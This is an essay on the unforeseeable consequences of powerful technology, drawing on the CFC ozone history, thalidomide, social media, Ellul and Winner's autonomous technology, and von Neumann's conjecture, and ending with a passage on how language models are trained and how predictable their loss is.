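# Unforeseeable Consequences of Advanced Technology and the Case for Developing It

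## What makes a consequence unforeseeable, and why it matters for justification

New technologies regularly have effects that their designers neither wanted nor expected. A more careful designer would have foreseen some of these effects, but no one could have foreseen others at the time. Effects of the second kind make it harder to justify building a powerful technology, because the usual defence is that its results will probably be good, and some of those results cannot be known in advance. Philosophers, economists and regulators have met this difficulty in debates over synthetic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. It is hardest to set aside for transformative technology, meaning technology that people expect to change society, or human beings themselves, at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

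### Intended, foreseen, unforeseen and unforeseeable effects

An effect is intended if the people who act want it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A doctor who prescribes a cancer drug intends to shrink the tumour. The doctor also expects the patient's hair to fall out but doesn't want it to, so the hair loss is foreseen but unintended. In everyday English, "unintended consequences" has come to suggest that nobody foresaw them, but quite often somebody did, weighed the harm against the benefit and went ahead.

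A consequence is unforeseen if the people who acted did not expect it, and unforeseeable if they could not have expected it at the time, even after reasonable inquiry. Unforeseeable consequences are therefore a subset of unforeseen ones. If an engineer skips the load calculation and does not expect the bridge to collapse, the collapse is unforeseen but was foreseeable.

Whether an effect was foreseeable depends on who was considering it, when, and how much inquiry could reasonably be expected of them. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing analysis of a set of historical case studies of hazards, separates institutional ignorance, where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. A harm can be unforeseeable to a ministry even though a few toxicologists already know about it. People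 could discover far more in advance if they had unlimited time and money. Since nobody does, the inquiry we expect should depend on the situation, and a company about to sell a product worldwide ought to look harder than a hobbyist. Calling a consequence unforeseeable is thus a moral judgement as well as a factual one, because it implies that nobody was obliged to investigate further.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to foresee what their actions will do, in a 1936 article called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He confined it to deliberate action, in which a person has a motive and chooses between alternatives, and he warned against assuming that unanticipated effects must be bad ones. He found five sources:

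- Ignorance. People lack the knowledge they would need, and some of this is sensible, since finding out costs time and effort that they need for other things.
- Error. People misread their situation, reason badly from it, or keep up a habit because it used to work.
- Immediate interest. They want the near result so much that they do not look past it.
- Basic values. They act because duty or faith demands it, and further consequences do not enter into the matter. Merton's example came from the sociologist Max Weber: Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty grew rich, and the wealth wore away the frugality.
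- Predictions that change what they predict. Karl Marx forecast that workers would sink deeper into misery, and the forecast itself encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

Three of Merton's five sources, error, interest and values, mostly explain why people miss things they could have foreseen. Unforeseeable consequences come from ignorance that no reasonable inquiry would have removed, and perhaps also from predictions that change what they predict, since a forecaster may have no way of telling how the public will react to the forecast. Any of the five could lead a developer to plead "we did not foresee it", but the much stronger plea "we could not have foreseen it" fits far fewer cases.

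### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

The standard tool for deciding under incomplete knowledge is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a firm that is considering whether to sell a new coolant. If all goes well, the product brings a benefit of 100 units. If it leaks, it does 300 units of harm. The firm knows from long experience with similar products that the chance of a leak is 10 percent. The expected value of selling is then

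0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−300) = 90 − 30 = 60.

Not selling is worth 0, so by this calculation the firm should sell. This is a decision under risk, meaning that the firm knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Now suppose that the coolant is of a new type and the evidence is compatible with any leak probability between 5 and 40 percent. The expected value then ranges from 80 down to −60, changing sign at a leak probability of 25 percent, near the middle of the range. The firm knows the possible outcomes, but the evidence does not settle their probabilities, so the firm is in deep uncertainty.

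Unawareness is a situation in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Suppose the coolant will do a kind of damage that is missing from the firm's list. The firm can still calculate its figure of 60, which looks as solid as before. A cautious analyst might add a catch-all entry for "something we have not thought of" and give it a probability of 1 percent. The known outcomes then contribute 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, and the total turns negative if the catch-all is worse than −5,940. The analyst has no basis for judging whether it is that bad, because estimating how bad an outcome would be normally requires having thought of it. Formal treatments of unawareness start from this problem.

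The European Environment Agency makes nearly the same distinctions, calling them risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and dates examples of each in its *Conclusions* to the same study. It classes antibiotics in animal feed as a case of uncertainty from 1969, because people knew that resistance might pass to humans but not how likely this was. It classes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance before 1959, and asbestos disease as a risk with known probabilities from 1965, although the fibre itself had not changed.

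### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1930 to 1987

Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. Around 1930, the American inventor Thomas Midgley Jr. and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them. These compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon do not burn or poison people in ordinary use. Output of one of them, CFC-12, rose from 545 tons in 1931 to 20,000 tons a year by 1945, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented*. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life on the ground from the sun's more damaging ultraviolet light.

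Could anyone have known this in 1930? Almost certainly not. The chemist F. Sherwood Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recounts what scientists understood and when. It was only in 1930 that Sydney Chapman gave the first successful explanation of the ozone layer, and Chapman's scheme involved nothing except different forms of oxygen. It seemed adequate for about thirty years. The reactions that matter for CFCs are chain reactions, and chemists discovered those only in the second half of the century. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule, and then:

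Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), passes it to a free oxygen atom (O) to make ordinary oxygen (O₂), and comes out unchanged. It can then repeat the cycle, removing many thousands of ozone molecules before something interrupts it. A chemist in 1930 lacked both the measurements and the idea that chlorine could destroy ozone this way. More safety testing would not have helped, since every additional test for poison or fire would have made people more confident in CFCs. They were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the altitude where sunlight breaks them apart.

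What people can foresee also depends on what their instruments can detect. A recent thought experiment, *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, estimates when satellites as good as today's would first have detected ozone loss caused by people. They would have detected it over the tropics in the late 1950s, when the cause was an older solvent, carbon tetrachloride. Nobody had such satellites in 1958, so this hypothetical detection does not make the loss any more foreseeable at the time.

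By 1973, the harm from CFCs was quite possibly foreseeable, since two chemists identified it about a year later. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of cooling fluids, describes how James Lovelock and colleagues reported in 1973 that nearly all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever made was still in the air. They were interested in the gases as tracers for studying the atmosphere, and wrote that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard". In 1974, Rowland and Mario Molina asked where the gases would end up, and published the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Other chemists had already raised the alarm about different man-made threats to ozone, such as exhaust from high-flying aircraft. How much earlier the harm could have been foreseen is open to dispute. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which contains the agency's case studies,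 put the first clear signal in 1974 and allow that some may see missed clues before then.

Once the possibility of ozone damage was known, debate turned to how large the damage would be. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that production at the 1977 level would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7 percent. Three years later the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer, with ozone over the Antarctic 60 percent below its earlier level for part of the year. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) write in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat had proved far worse than forecast. Chemists had predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage ozone through reactions between gases, but they did not foresee the hole because it came from reactions on the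 surfaces of cloud particles, which they knew almost nothing about.

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50 percent cut in CFC emissions by 1999, and they soon tightened it to a complete ban. The ban also came as a surprise. In Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, Rowland says that in December 1973 an international ban within two decades would have seemed "not very likely". By the 1980s manufacturers were using CFCs in foams, solvents and sprays as well as refrigerators, and these uses were much harder to undo than the use of 545 tons of coolant. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become known only after it has become hard to change.

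### Knowing that something will go wrong without knowing what

People can foresee that a technology will have unplanned effects without being able to say what those effects will be. Nobody in 1930 could have predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, but somebody could have predicted that a new family of chemicals, manufactured by the thousand tons and released into the air, would do something nobody had planned. The European Environment Agency calls it a "virtual certainty" that some factors will fall outside any risk assessment.

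The agency argues that this general knowledge is useful, and that CFCs carried three warning signs from the start: they were artificial and new, they persisted in the environment, and they would spread everywhere. People could have deduced from these facts that any problem would take many years to go away. That seems right, but the signs show how hard a mistake would be to reverse and are a poor guide to whether there is one. A substance can have all three and do no harm. Lovelock's group found the persistence and the spread in its own measurements and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. The signs do help in choosing between substances. If two coolants work equally well and one breaks down within weeks, a buyer who has no idea what might go wrong with either still has a reason to prefer that one.

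### The argument against developing powerful technology

With these distinctions in place, the challenge to developing powerful technology can take a definite form.

1. Powerful technologies have large consequences that nobody can foresee while developing them.
2. Developing a technology is justified only if there is good reason to expect its consequences, taken as a whole, to be acceptable.
3. If large consequences of a technology are unforeseeable, there is no good reason to expect the whole to be acceptable.
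4. Therefore developing powerful technologies is not justified.

Premise 3 is a separate claim from the first two premises, and the conclusion does not follow without it. It is easy to leave out because it sounds like a restatement of them.

Plenty of history supports premise 1. Harremoës and colleagues suggest that scientific innovation seems to be outpacing our ability to predict its effects, and CFCs fit that description well. But the fourteen hazards in the volume were included because they turned out badly, so they show that large unforeseen harms occur but not how often. Several of the hazards were also foreseeable, and regulators ignored warnings about them for decades. Premise 1 also covers good surprises, as Merton would have insisted.

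Premise 2 is about the reasons available at the time of the decision. The ozone hole does not by itself show that Midgley chose badly in 1930, when the known alternatives could kill people in their homes, just as harmless CFCs would not have shown that he chose well. A further question is how much evidence counts as "good reason". The European Environment Agency notes that the level of proof officials demand before acting against a hazard can range from reasonable grounds for concern to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it treats the choice of level as a political decision with serious ethical implications. The same choice arises for evidence of safety. Hardly any new product would pass if premise 2 required something close to proof, but many would if it required only a favourable balance of the evidence.

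Premise 3 depends on the difference between knowing that there will be surprises and knowing what they will be. A life insurer cannot say which customers will die this year, but it has excellent reason to expect a profit because it has records of many similar lives. Anyone who rejects premise 3 needs comparable evidence for a technology that may be unlike anything before it, while anyone who defends the premise needs to explain why the long record of past inventions, good and bad, does not count as such evidence.

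The argument as a whole also faces the objection that not developing a technology has unforeseeable consequences too. If manufacturers had held CFCs back in 1930, some households would have kept refrigerators with poisonous coolants and others would have gone without. Chemists might have turned to another compound, with effects that nobody can now trace. The European Environment Agency, though sympathetic to precaution, accepts that too much of it leads to lost innovations and neglected lines of research. If premise 2 applies to every choice, then holding back may also fail the test, in which case the argument rules out both options.

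A defender of the argument can reply that the two options are not equivalent. Holding back might keep the world closer to conditions people have experienced, or people might bear more responsibility for what they bring about than for what they leave undone. Both replies need further support, since the first is doubtful wherever the existing situation is changing fast or doing serious harm, and the second is contested in ethics. If both fail, we are left with cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences. That would count against a decision to stop as much as against a decision to build.

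## How technologies outgrow their designers' purposes

The argument against developing powerful technology begins with the claim that it has large consequences nobody can foresee. How often that happens depends partly on how much designers settle in advance. It is natural to assume that they settle most of it. On this view, an engineer shapes some material to serve a purpose, and people then either use the product for that purpose or misuse it. If so, a designer who thought hard enough about the purpose would know roughly what the product would do.

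### The designer fallacy

In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the American philosopher Don Ihde (2008) rejects the belief that a designer's intention fixes what a technology is for. He calls this belief the "designer fallacy", after the intentional fallacy, a term the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley introduced in 1946 for the mistake of thinking that what a poet meant decides what the poem means. They argued that readers have to go by the words, so the poem does not mean something the poet intended but failed to put into them. Ihde argues that designers likewise cannot fix how people use an artefact, because materials have possibilities and limits that nobody chose, and because users belong to cultures with their own habits.

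Ihde also claims that one artefact can settle into several stable uses, a property he calls multistability. A lesson on his work by the online course provider FutureLearn explains the idea with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that can be seen with either of two faces in front. Nothing in the lines makes either view the right one. The lesson's technological examples are the typewriter and the telephone, which inventors developed as aids for blind or hard-of-hearing people and which soon became ordinary equipment in offices and homes.

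The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gives similar cases in *Autonomous Technology*, noting that Pascal and Leibniz had no idea what people would one day do with calculating machines. The thought is much older. Healy's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* retells a story of Plato's in which the god Theuth presents writing as an aid to memory and wisdom, and King Thamus answers that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do.

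The designer's intention still helps determine whether a technology is working. A refrigerator that does not cool is broken, even if it serves well as a cupboard, because its makers built it to cool. A thing's material also limits its uses, as Ihde accepts. He argues that knowing the designer's purpose is not enough to know how people will use a technology. According to the philosopher Rosenberger, Ihde thinks that multistable technologies defy prediction but that designers must still forecast as well as they can.

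### New uses, side effects and mass adoption

A technology can outgrow its purpose simply because people find another use for it. The ARPANET was the US military research network from which the internet grew. Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built it, gave two objectives in its history of the project: to learn how to connect computers so that they could interact in many ways, and to make computer research more productive by sharing resources. The early plans made no provision for personal messages. Network email arrived in 1971, and History of Computer Communications, an online history, calls it the biggest surprise by far. The engineers had aimed at "a very broad class of interactions", which probably helped email emerge. A more general design makes it harder to infer from its purpose how people will use it.

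A product can have physical side effects even when it does what people want from it. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative with fewer side effects than its rivals, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused malformations in thousands of children, and by 1961 most countries had taken it off the market. Andrews (2024) notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that chemical reasoning would have misled the company, since thalidomide combines two compounds, each fairly harmless, and that animal trials did mislead it, because they showed none of the harm that later appeared in humans.

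Better procedures would probably have reduced the harm from thalidomide. Grünenthal hurried the drug to market and sold it over the counter instead of trying it on a small number of people first. It ignored early reports from local physicians and kept no log of them, so a doctor who saw one malformed child could not know that others were seeing the same. In the United States, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application. None of them found the data satisfactory, and approval was still pending when the applicant gave up. Their doubts about the evidence of safety were enough to keep the drug out, so they did not have to predict malformations.

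Other effects depend on how many people use a technology, so a small trial will miss them. In 2006 Facebook launched its Newsfeed, a stream of posts that an algorithm selects for each user. The feed brought in users and advertising money, but also hoaxes, scams, pornography and hate speech, which the company dealt with piecemeal. A trial with a thousand students would have shown whether people liked the feed, but not what campaigners and swindlers would write once it reached a large part of the electorate, because a thousand students are too small an audience to attract propaganda. Andrews notes that social media platforms run local trials only to confirm technical performance, and then launch at full scale.

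How much damage the Newsfeed did is less clear. Andrews holds that social media algorithms spurred partisanship, misinformation and violence on an unprecedented scale, but also says that early behavioural research was inconsistent and that more recent work suggests modest negative effects. Both could be true if small effects on each user add up across a population, or if a few countries suffered most of the harm, but the research alone does not establish that the harm was unprecedented in scale.

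### Changed behaviour, ownerless networks and thresholds

People adjust their behaviour to a new device, sometimes in ways that cancel its benefit. In the 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*, the historian Edward Tenner called such results revenge effects. Merrill (1999), reviewing the book, stresses that these are more than side effects or trade-offs. Drowsiness from a painkiller is a side effect, but headaches from it are a revenge effect, because the drug is causing the kind of trouble it was supposed to remove.

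Publishers Weekly's review of *Why Things Bite Back* lists, among Tenner's examples, flood control that encourages people to settle on land that floods. Suppose that 100 houses stand on a plain where the chance of a flood is 1 in 20 each year, so an average of 5 houses flood per year. A new embankment cuts the chance to 1 in 100, the plain now seems safe, and builders put up another 900 houses. An average of 10 houses then flood per year (1,000 × 0.01), twice as many as before, even though each house is safer. Whether the town is worse off also depends on what the 900 new households gained by living there. Tenner's explanation, quoted on the website Farnam Street, is that new devices react with "real people in real situations" in ways we could not foresee. That is too generous to the planners, who could expect the same result on the next river once they had seen it on one.

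In some systems nobody can manage the adjustments. The Defense Communications Agency operated the ARPANET from 1975. The internet has bodies that hand out addresses and agree on standards, but none that decides what people use it for. In 1997 Healy used the internet as an example of what the psychologist Dietrich Dörner calls dynamics, where a system changes state without any central agent in control. Dörner says people also misjudge systems because the parts are numerous and interconnected, some of them are out of sight, and the model people rely on may be wrong. All of this applied to the early internet. An engineer could specify how data would travel, but could not see most of the users or decide what they would connect next. Healy concluded that "we cannot begin to anticipate the consequences". This was a little too strong, since Healy had just listed changes in how people meet, do business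 and share information, and those changes went much further.

A system can also absorb a change for some time and then shift abruptly. Winner cites a case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders adopted it because it let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer became wild again, and only organised groups of snowmobiles could then round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford a machine and its upkeep, and they sold their animals. A highly egalitarian society became a hierarchical one "almost overnight", in Winner's words. The Skolts had deliberately adopted the snowmobile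 for a good reason, but they had not chosen the changes that followed. The turning point was probably the loss of tameness, because after that families could no longer choose to herd on skis.

### Inventions that work before anyone knows why

Inventors often get a thing to work before anybody understands it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) write in *Introductory essay* that the steam engine was in no real sense an application of existing science. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* argues that such inventions have a narrow epistemic base, meaning little knowledge of why they work, and that this makes surprises likely. One of its examples is the Haber-Bosch process of 1912, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. By 2000, 40 percent of the protein in the world's crops depended on it. Nobody suspected until long after 1912 that nitrates from the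 fields would feed huge algal blooms and create "dead zones" in coastal waters, where too little oxygen remains for fish to live.

The Haber-Bosch process had a narrow epistemic base, because chemists found its catalyst by trial and error and for decades could not explain in detail how it worked. But even a complete theory of the catalyst would not have helped them predict dead zones, which are a matter of marine biology. People can understand why a technology works without knowing how it will affect its surroundings. The inventors of chlorofluorocarbons, for example, understood well why their compounds worked but did not foresee the damage to the ozone layer. So although a narrow epistemic base is a reason to expect surprises, technologies with a broad one can also produce them.

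### Has technology as a whole become autonomous?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much broader claim than any one of these cases can support. He used *la technique* to mean all the methods people have rationally developed for efficiency, in management and schooling as much as in engineering. Ellul held that technique has become autonomous, governed by its own laws and no longer bound by tradition. Winner admits that this idea seems bizarre on the surface, but he examines many versions of it and supplies much of the argument for it.

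1. Each major technology requires others, so adopting one commits people to more. Cars need roads, fuel, factories and repair shops.
2. When people choose between methods they choose the more efficient one, and values that conflict with efficiency lose.
3. The effects of all these technologies combine into results that no person or institution chose.
4. Therefore technology as a whole sets its own course, and human purposes no longer direct it.

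Winner calls premise 1 the technological imperative, and illustrates premise 3 with an oil tanker that breaks up on the rocks. People chose the ship's design and its route, but it makes little sense to say that society chose the spill. He stops short of Ellul's conclusion, however. In his view, people have let technology drift by ignoring its political side, and could do more to direct it. According to the encyclopedia article *Autonomous Technology*, he sees technology as only "semiautonomous".

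Sociologists who study the social shaping of technology reply that innovation is "influenced by social choices at every point", as *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* puts it. The standard example is the bicycle, from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). In the nineteenth century, the modern design competed with one that had a very large front wheel, and it won because people came to regard the bicycle as transport and no longer mainly as sport. This counts against premise 2, because there is no fact about which design is more efficient until people have decided what a bicycle is for. A large front wheel carries the rider further with each turn of the pedals, which suits a racer, whereas a commuter cares more about avoiding falls.

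MacKenzie and Wajcman think it is partly true that technology changes society, but false that it develops independently of society. The same technology can affect societies differently. The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with bringing about feudalism, because it let armoured men fight on horseback and only a landed warrior class could afford to do so. Yet the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Existing technology also limits what engineers do next, but MacKenzie and Wajcman describe it as a resource that engineers can always use in more than one way.

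Ellul's defenders answer that the bicycle is irrelevant because their thesis is about the whole technological system, and they allow that social factors cause "superficial variances" within it. Ellul himself grants in *The Technological System* that no technology can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. But if every example of people steering a technology counts as superficial, nothing could count against the thesis. Some examples also look more than superficial. Governments banned chlorofluorocarbons, and the Amish, as Andrews mentions, deliberate before they let members adopt a new technology. A defender could fairly say that the Amish are few and that the ban left refrigeration in place.

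Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion does not follow from it. Nobody directs how English develops, but that does not mean English directs itself, since it consists entirely of what its speakers do. Tenner holds a similar middle position. According to Invention & Technology's review of *Why Things Bite Back*, he denies both that technology is an irresistible force and that good management can predict and control its effects.

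The weaker claim, that particular technologies exceed anyone's control, is much more plausible. Social shaping gives it some support, because when many groups each make a few of the choices, none of them chooses the outcome. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that people who adopt a technology may be choosing far more than they realise, and that forecasts of the consequences are often wrong. But the claim is not true of every technology that has surprised its makers. The harm thalidomide did was a terrible surprise, but governments could still take the drug off the market. Facebook can change the Newsfeed or switch it off at any time. The internet and artificial fertiliser are better examples, because stopping either would require agreement among billions of people who depend on it.

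### "Unintended" as an excuse

At the Nuremberg trial Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, warned of "unleashed technology", and later held it partly responsible for the extent of the regime's crimes. Winner calls the excuse intelligible but unjustifiable. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, find a milder form of it in everyday talk about design. They combine several conversations they have had into one between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for "smart cities". He praises a central traffic system that could clear a path for ambulances. She replies that it would make mass surveillance possible, that a hack or a breakdown could spread across the whole city, and that patients who reach the hospital sooner may still wait there for hours. "Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." His reply ends the discussion, although she has just told him what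 the consequences are.

Parvin and Pollock trace the trouble to later writers who replaced Merton's word *unanticipated* with *unintended*. They cite the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argues that the confusion is convenient for academics, who can then treat policy makers as ignorant of harms that they often knew about. Parvin and Pollock also describe an "angel trick", in which a designer claims authority over one narrow area, such as traffic, but no power over anything else, like an angel who only carries out orders. Winner had already written in 1977 that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that plans for new technology seldom include anything to prevent them. He thought innovators count on pleasant surprises and accept the unpleasant ones that come with them.

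The objection is partly right, but critics of a new technology can usually name many harms, most of which never happen. The accurate warning that stands out in hindsight was one of dozens at the time. So a warning shows that a harm was foreseeable only if people then had some reason to take it more seriously than the others.

Even by that standard, several stock examples of unintended consequences fail. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and workers making the petrol additive died of it in 1924, yet Bocconi University lists leaded petrol among its surprises. The military use of cheap civilian drones is another poor example. Drones began as military equipment, and Andrews reports that some analysts asked whether cheap ones would make it easier to start a war, though many strategists kept treating civilian and military drones as separate subjects. Building on flood plains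 behind new embankments also fails, as does everything on the smart-city critic's list.

Whether the makers of thalidomide and the Newsfeed could have foreseen the harm depends on the date. The chemists at Grünenthal had little reason to expect birth defects in 1957, but after physicians began to report trouble, children were harmed because the company ignored the reports. Scams had long been common on the internet by 2006, so Facebook could have expected those. The political effects were harder to predict. Early commentators compared social media to the printing press and expected both good and bad effects, which was correct but too vague to act on. Clear evidence of harm came later, and after that Facebook could no longer claim not to know.

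The objection does not apply to every case. Nobody in 1912 had grounds to connect an ammonia factory with dead fish in a distant bay, and the Skolts had no earlier snowmobile revolution to learn from. The effects of chlorofluorocarbons were also unforeseeable, at least until the early 1970s. Email is a borderline case. Its arrival surprised the network's planners, but they might have guessed it, because people who shared a single computer had been leaving each other messages since the 1960s. They could not have guessed in 1971 what a few billion people would later do with the network.

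### What it means to escape a purpose

A technology can reasonably be said to have exceeded its designers' purpose when it has stable uses or important effects that nobody could have worked out from that purpose alone. Nearly every major technology has done so. Saying that a technology has *escaped* its designers' purpose should also mean that no person or institution can bring those uses and effects back under control without giving up more than people would accept. This is true of fewer technologies, and to varying degrees. Both claims can hold for a technology that has no aims of its own and is shaped by human choices at every stage.

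Escaping control is also different from being unforeseeable. Planners know that people will settle behind flood defences, yet that settlement can still get beyond anyone's control, while thalidomide did unexpected harm and was then withdrawn. The argument that powerful technologies have large unforeseeable consequences therefore needs cases like the dead zones, not just any consequence that people have called unintended. The same goes for benefits. Tenner writes, in a passage that the review *Things Do Indeed Bite Back* quotes, that "the real benefits usually are not the ones that we expected", but a developer is no more justified in counting on unexpected benefits than a critic is in counting on unknown harms.

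## Machines that do more than their makers specified

The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons knew how the gases would behave inside a refrigerator, but not what they would do after leaking out. Some engineers know much less about their own product. Like plant breeders, they set up a process, let it run, and find out afterwards what it has made. Because surprise is part of this method, it seems natural to expect more unforeseeable consequences from it than from ordinary engineering.

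### Von Neumann's conjecture

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the problem in 1948, in a lecture on automata, or self-operating machines, at the California Institute of Technology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had earlier shown that a network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that can be described unambiguously in a finite number of words. As Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) recount in *Living with Uncertainty*, von Neumann questioned whether people can describe their most complex behaviour so completely. They can explain how to recognise a triangle whatever its size or position, but it is much harder to explain fully how they notice that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann conjectured that the simplest description of such behaviour may be a description of the network that produces it.

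For example, a device might look at a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, and answer yes or no. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, more than 10¹²⁰, so nobody could list all its answers, but a wiring diagram with a few thousand connections would fit in a book. If the device answers yes whenever more than half the squares are black, that rule describes its behaviour completely and is far shorter than the diagram. The conjecture is that some machines have no such rule, so the only way to find out what they do is to build or simulate them and watch.

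Von Neumann also thought that a machine's organisation could only decay below a certain threshold of complexity but could increase above it. He supposed that at this same threshold a machine's structure becomes simpler to describe than its behaviour. He predicted that the builders of automata would one day be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

Von Neumann's claim is an unproven conjecture about complete descriptions. A partial description can still be short and useful. For example, anyone can predict that heating a sealed bottle of gas will raise the pressure, even though nobody can follow the individual molecules. So even if von Neumann was right about some machine, we would still have to ask which facts about it we can predict.

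### Losing control by design

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished making from acting. A carpenter makes a table from a plan, and the work is over when the table is finished. Someone who acts, such as the founder of a political movement, begins a process without knowing where it will end. Arendt believed that modern science had begun "to act into nature". Experimenters at first only watched natural processes, then provoked them under chosen conditions, and eventually created processes that would never have occurred on earth without them, some of which nobody could reverse. Arendt concluded that such work draws on the human capacity for action and shares its unpredictability.

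Dupuy and Grinbaum combine Arendt's idea with von Neumann's and apply both to nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules.

1. Nanotechnologists, especially those who hope to merge their field with biology and computing, want to reproduce the powers of living things. One of these is the power to organise themselves and become more complex.
2. Nobody can work out from the design of such a system what it will do.
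3. Engineers who succeed will therefore have set off processes that they do not control.
4. So people will lose control of their creations "by design", and not through an error like the sorcerer's apprentice's.

Dupuy and Grinbaum expect the engineers of the future to know that they have succeeded "when they are surprised by their own creations". They admit that most nanotechnology in 2005 was about new materials, where the worry is about poisoning. They are concerned instead about the ambition to make things that surprise their makers, which they think can cause ethical problems whether or not anyone fulfils it. They propose a new method of assessing technology as it develops.

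Dupuy and Grinbaum move too quickly from surprise to loss of control, since people can still withdraw a product that has surprised them, as they did with thalidomide. Whether they can do so in time depends on how fast the process runs and how far it spreads. An unpredictable process is harder to control, but that is a weaker conclusion than theirs.

Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007), in *Nanomachine*, question whether nanotechnologists even aim to build machines that do more than their makers specified. They contrast two kinds of machine. A Cartesian machine, such as a clock, consists of separate parts, each with a function that the designer gave it, and the designer understands all of it. A complex machine in von Neumann's sense has properties that nobody can deduce from its parts. They then examine the machines proposed by K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer whose 1986 book *Engines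 of Creation* made nanomachines famous, and find them mostly Cartesian. Drexler's machines have tiny gears, motors and levers, and he treats molecules as rigid blocks. His book uses the phrase "complex machines" to mean many simple machines put together. Even the "assembler", which was to build things molecule by molecule, needs material, energy and instructions from outside.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that lack of control is the essence of nanotechnology, but it works less well as reassurance. Drexler also imagined replicators, machines that copy themselves, which inspired the "grey goo" scenario in which they multiply without limit. Even if we understood every part of a replicator as well as we understand a clock, the population could still grow out of control. Dupuy and Grinbaum had also said that their case did not depend on Drexler's assemblers.

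In *Technology Naturalized*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues that technical reach can exceed scientific understanding, and he locates the difficulty in how people relate to the finished technology. He draws a contrast with Max Weber's example of a streetcar. Few passengers know how a streetcar works, but they could find out, and they can see whether it is running. Many scientists deny that a genetic modification in food goes on acting after someone has eaten it. If it did, nobody could perceive it acting, tell whether it was still working or switch it off, and reading a book on genetics would not help. Nordmann says that people are subject to such a technology without understanding it, as they were to nature before science.

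Nordmann accepts that engineers need quite traditional understanding and control to build these technologies. Their understanding falls short later, once the product is released. With AI it falls short earlier, because engineers understand how they make the product but don't understand in any detail what they have made. On the other hand, a user can see a chatbot's answers and close the chat window.

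### A model is trained, not written out

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Engineers write the program that adjusts the model's numbers, but nobody writes rules for answering chemistry questions or refusing to help a thief. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of text.

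This first stage is called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the program rewards the model for good answers and successful work, which changes the numbers further. The resulting model is completely described by a list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy. But people can't tell from those numbers what the model will do, which is close to what von Neumann had in mind.

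Some properties of a model are easier to predict than others. Developers have a good record of forecasting how well a model will predict text on average, a mixed record of forecasting which particular tasks it will be able to do, and a poor record of forecasting how it will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

### Average loss and the break of 2026

The usual measure of average performance is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, computes it from the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, such as the word after "I really like". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in a text. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two correct tokens, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Lower is better, and a model that was always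 certain and always right would score 0.

Developers can predict this number very well for a model they are about to train, just as one can predict the pressure in the bottle. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts rest on scaling laws, which are smooth curves that relate loss to computing power and data.

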